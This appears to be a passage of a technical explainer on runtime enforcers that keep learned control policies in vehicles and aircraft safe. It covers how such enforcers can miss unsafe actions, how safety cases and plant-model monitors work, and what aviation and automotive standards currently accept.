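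An enforcer can pass a large test and still perform poorly on the road if the test contains too few hard cases. Suppose it misses one unsafe proposal in 100 in heavy rain and none in other weather. Heavy rain makes up 10% of unsafe proposals in operation but only 0.1% of the test cases. In operation, the enforcer misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000, which gives 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. A test of 30,000 proposals contains only 30 from heavy rain, and the enforcer has a 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, chance of stopping them all. It will therefore probably pass, and the test will seem to show a miss rate ten times lower than the real one.

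van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that the data a learned system meets in operation rarely have the same distribution as its training data, and the same problem affects test cases. In operation, the mismatch may show up as interventions that cluster in conditions the tests hardly covered. The log may not identify misses directly, but engineers can use the recorded states to work out afterwards whether the plant ever left the set S that the enforcer was supposed to keep it in. Such an excursion may reveal a miss even if no collision followed.

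An enforcer can also reach the right answer too late. Suppose the policy proposes 10⁻² unsafe actions per hour, and one check in a million misses its deadline, so the action goes ahead before the check finishes. If delays are unrelated to whether the proposal is unsafe, late checks add only 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. But a crowded junction may both slow the check and make the policy more likely to propose an unsafe action. If one check in 1,000 is late when the proposal is unsafe, late checks add 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

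Tests on a fast workstation may not reveal that the enforcer's checks finish too late, so engineers need to time the enforcer on the vehicle's own computer, under its heaviest load. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In operation, late checks are easy to count if the enforcer records when each check starts and finishes. A safer design hands control to the backup whenever a check does not finish in time.

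### What a safety case has to establish

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a policy with an enforcer, it has to support at least six claims.

| Claim | How it can be false | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is complete | Nobody wrote a rule for some hazard | Hazard analysis, accident and near-miss reports, review by experienced operators |
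| The plant model is valid | The brakes are weaker than the model assumes | Measurements under extreme conditions, comparison of predictions with results during operation |
| The enforcer is correct | Its code contains an error, or it answers too late | Proof or exhaustive check of the code, timing tests on the deployed computer |
| The sensors are adequate | They miss an obstacle or report a plausible wrong value | Detection tests by distance and weather, records of faults, separate measurements |
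| The backup works | It has broken down unnoticed, or stopping is itself dangerous | Proof under the plant model, regular trials, tests from the edge of S |
| Nothing bypasses the enforcer | A second route leads to the brakes or the bank | Inspection of connections and permissions, attempts to break in |

It is especially hard to establish that the requirement is complete, because a proof can only show that the system obeys the rules people have written. Van Wesel and Goodloe contrast a rule that a monitor can easily check, such as keeping at least 10 metres from the vehicle in front, with "do not behave erratically". Drivers understand the second rule well enough to follow it, but it is difficult to express formally.

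A backup that rarely acts may break without anyone noticing. Suppose it breaks down once per 10,000 hours on average and mechanics test it every 100 hours. A breakdown then goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average, so the backup is out of order 0.5% of the time. With one unsafe proposal per 100 hours, this adds

0.005 × 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour

which is fifty times the rate of 10⁻⁶ calculated at the start. If the car tests its backup automatically every hour, the figure falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷. ASTM accordingly requires designers to ensure that the system detects and handles failures in the monitor, the switch and the backup.

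ASTM also requires designers to work out where the enforcer provides protection. They identify the operating conditions in which each monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour, and those in which each backup can keep the system safe. The system's coverage is

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …)

where each M is the set of conditions for one monitor and each B the set for one backup. A condition belongs to the coverage if at least one monitor and at least one backup work there. For example, if the monitor works in rain but not fog, and the backup works in rain but not on ice, then rain is covered and fog and ice are not. The designer must ensure that the system is only used within its coverage. It is safest to apply the formula to one hazard at a time. Otherwise, a monitor that detects lane departures could make a road count as covered even though nothing there detects obstacles.

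An assessor can add the failure rates for sensor faults, late checks and backup breakdowns to get an upper bound on their combined failure rate, even if the faults are related, but there is no such rate for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose building assurance from tests, proofs and runtime enforcement together, but list combining such evidence as an open research problem. They suggest specifying the conditions under which each component's output is reliable, and having the component output "unknown" when those conditions fail. An enforcer could then slow the system down when a distance reading is unreliable.

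### Checking the plant model during operation

Even a proof that an enforcer works depends on the plant model, which may stop being accurate after deployment. Fulton and Platzer describe a tool called ModelPlex that turns a verified model into two runtime checks. The controller monitor tests whether the proof allows the proposed action. The model monitor tests whether the model allows the plant's last movement. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the checks are correct.

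Suppose a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared in the model, plus or minus 0.5 for disturbances. In a tenth of a second, the car should slow by between 0.55 and 0.65 metres per second. If it slows by only 0.4, no permitted disturbance could cause this, and the model monitor reports a violation. Fulton and Platzer argue that the permitted range must also include unlikely disturbances, because one with a probability of 5% may still occur during a long drive.

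Engineers can learn from the model monitor that the proof no longer applies, but perhaps too late to prevent an accident. On the wet road in the earlier braking example, the monitor would detect the weak braking one control period after the brakes came on, when the car no longer had room to stop.

It is also unclear what the system should do after a violation, since the proof for the backup may depend on the same model. Fulton and Platzer's method, Justified Speculative Control, restricts the policy to provably safe actions while the model fits and allows any action when it doesn't. In a refined version, training rewards the policy for reducing the difference between prediction and observation, which in experiments quickly brought it back to states that the model covered. Safety is not guaranteed while the model doesn't fit, unless the model's error has a known limit.

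A more cautious approach keeps several models and allows an action only if it is safe under every model that observations have not ruled out. For the car, engineers might include a dry road with a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a wet road with 4 and an icy road with 1. The car begins by keeping the long distance that ice requires. If it then brakes at 2, the road cannot be icy but could still be wet, and the car would have to brake harder than 4 to rule that out. The method works only if one of the models describes the real road, and the car must reconsider the models it has ruled out whenever the surface may have changed.

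### Repairing a policy after violations

Engineers can also use data from operation to improve the policy. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) do this for systems with unknown dynamics. They start with a trained policy and a barrier certificate, which is also a trained network and may be wrong. A monitor watches the system run and records states that violate either the safety requirement or one of the certificate's conditions. They then retrain the policy and certificate with the new data, and repeat the process until the monitor finds no more violations.

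Monitoring the certificate gives warning before any accident. The invariant for the simple cruise control required the gap in metres to exceed the closing speed in metres per second by at least 5. When the vehicle ahead braked sharply, this difference fell to 4.16. A monitor that checked only for collisions would have recorded nothing, but one that checked the certificate would have reported a violation while the gap was still almost 5 metres. Yu and colleagues also built a monitor that estimates the time left before a violation and warns if it is too short.

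The repair improved the safety of policies on two simulated control tasks, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee correctness without knowing more about the plant. When the monitor stops finding violations, the assessor can apply the 3/n bound to the clean runs. Runs from before the last round of training do not count towards n, because they tested a different policy. Starting states that engineers used for the repair are also poor test cases, because the policy may have adapted to them.

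Repair can make an enforcer's log look better without making the system safer. Suppose engineers retrain the cruise control on the unsafe proposals that its enforcer caught, and this eliminates 90% of them, reducing unsafe proposals from one per 100 hours to about one per 1,000. But the training data did not include the proposals that the enforcer missed. If those continue at the same rate, the failure rate is still 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the enforcer now misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. Multiplying the new proposal rate by the old miss rate would therefore give a failure rate ten times too low.

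### What standards and regulators accept

In aviation, ASTM accepts runtime enforcement as an alternative or an addition to verifying a complex component during design. A drone may use a component that was not developed to aviation standards, even if its source code is unavailable, but the monitor, switch, backup and input checks must meet the level of rigour set by the safety assessment. The manufacturer can also update the unverified component after certification with less additional approval work.

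ASTM demands much less of the learned component. It recommends against, but does not prohibit, using runtime assurance "as a substitute for poor complex function design". This advice matters especially when the policy is updated. If an enforcer misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000 and a new version of the policy makes unsafe proposals ten times as often, failures also become ten times as frequent. ASTM also notes that when the standard was written, there was no accepted official guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components, so following the standard does not by itself bring approval.

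SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards, are preparing a guideline on the learned component. Their presentation to the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a draft that covers only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before deployment. The first edition would therefore not cover a policy trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), even if that policy no longer changed.

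The draft also excludes the most safety-critical uses. Aviation assigns components assurance levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E, and the draft goes no higher than C. An enforcer might help a component qualify, because the existing guideline for aircraft systems, ARP4754A, can allow a lower level for one component if an independent component with a higher level protects against its failure. A single cause that could make both fail would undermine the case for the lower level.

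SAE International and EUROCAE had planned to publish the guideline in June 2026, but the web page of the EUROCAE working group responsible, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the guideline lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Researchers are already working on more critical uses. For example, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds an explicit safety argument for a learned component at level A.

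The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires both evidence about the learned component and protection around it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists four parts of its framework: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence on training data, robustness and performance within a declared operating domain, and for monitoring after deployment. It adds that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that putting a human in the loop is not enough.

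EASA may not require qualification for an AI tool that an aviation company uses in its work, such as software that helps engineers, if somebody fully and independently verifies the tool's output. This exception does not directly apply to a policy flying an aircraft, where an enforcer usually checks that an action is safe but not that it is correct in every other respect.

Much of the European framework is still under development. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released proposed guidance that for the first time covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August.

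The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also expects evidence about the technology itself. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The FAA's slides on the roadmap (2024) list runtime assurance as a topic under "Safety for AI" and distinguish models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that continued learning may weaken a system's "original safety profile". An enforcer limits what such a system can do, but changes in the policy could still make any measured miss rate out of date.

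UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous road vehicle to produce a safety case. It does not prescribe an architecture or set a maximum failure rate. An enforcer therefore strengthens the safety case only to the extent that the developer has evidence that the enforcer works as claimed.

### Records from operation

The US Air Force has used an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters since 2014. ASTM presents this kind of system as an example of runtime assurance in which the pilot takes the place of the unverified policy. The pilot stays in control until a collision with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft's path is clear of terrain. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

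These rescues are good evidence that an enforcer can protect an aircraft without a model of whoever is flying it. They do not give a miss rate, because that requires knowing how often the system should have acted and did not. Counting an event as a rescue also depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered in time. Avoiding the ground is easier than driving in traffic, because the ground does not move and the aircraft can carry a map of it. A learned policy might also make unsafe proposals in situations where a trained pilot rarely would.

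Waymo's driverless taxis provide much more data, but the data are about a complete system. Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. At an average of 20 miles an hour, a fleet would take 5 million hours to drive 100 million miles, more than the 3 million hours in the cruise control example. A large fleet can therefore collect enough data to measure low failure rates directly, though mostly after deployment and across different versions of the software.

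The comparison does not isolate the effect of an enforcer, because the driving policy, sensors, maps and choice of where and when to operate also affect the outcome. To measure an enforcer's contribution, engineers would need to know what would have happened without it. They could replay recorded interventions in a simulator with the enforcer switched off, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulator represented other drivers.

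A crash rate also leaves out failures in which a driverless car hits nothing. Suppose the car enters a stretch of motorway closed for construction, steering around the police cars holding back traffic. If it hits nothing, the crash rate does not change, and an enforcer that checked only for collisions might have allowed all of the car's actions. To prevent them, the enforcer would need a rule that the car must stay off closed roads and obey police, and sensors that can recognise a closure.
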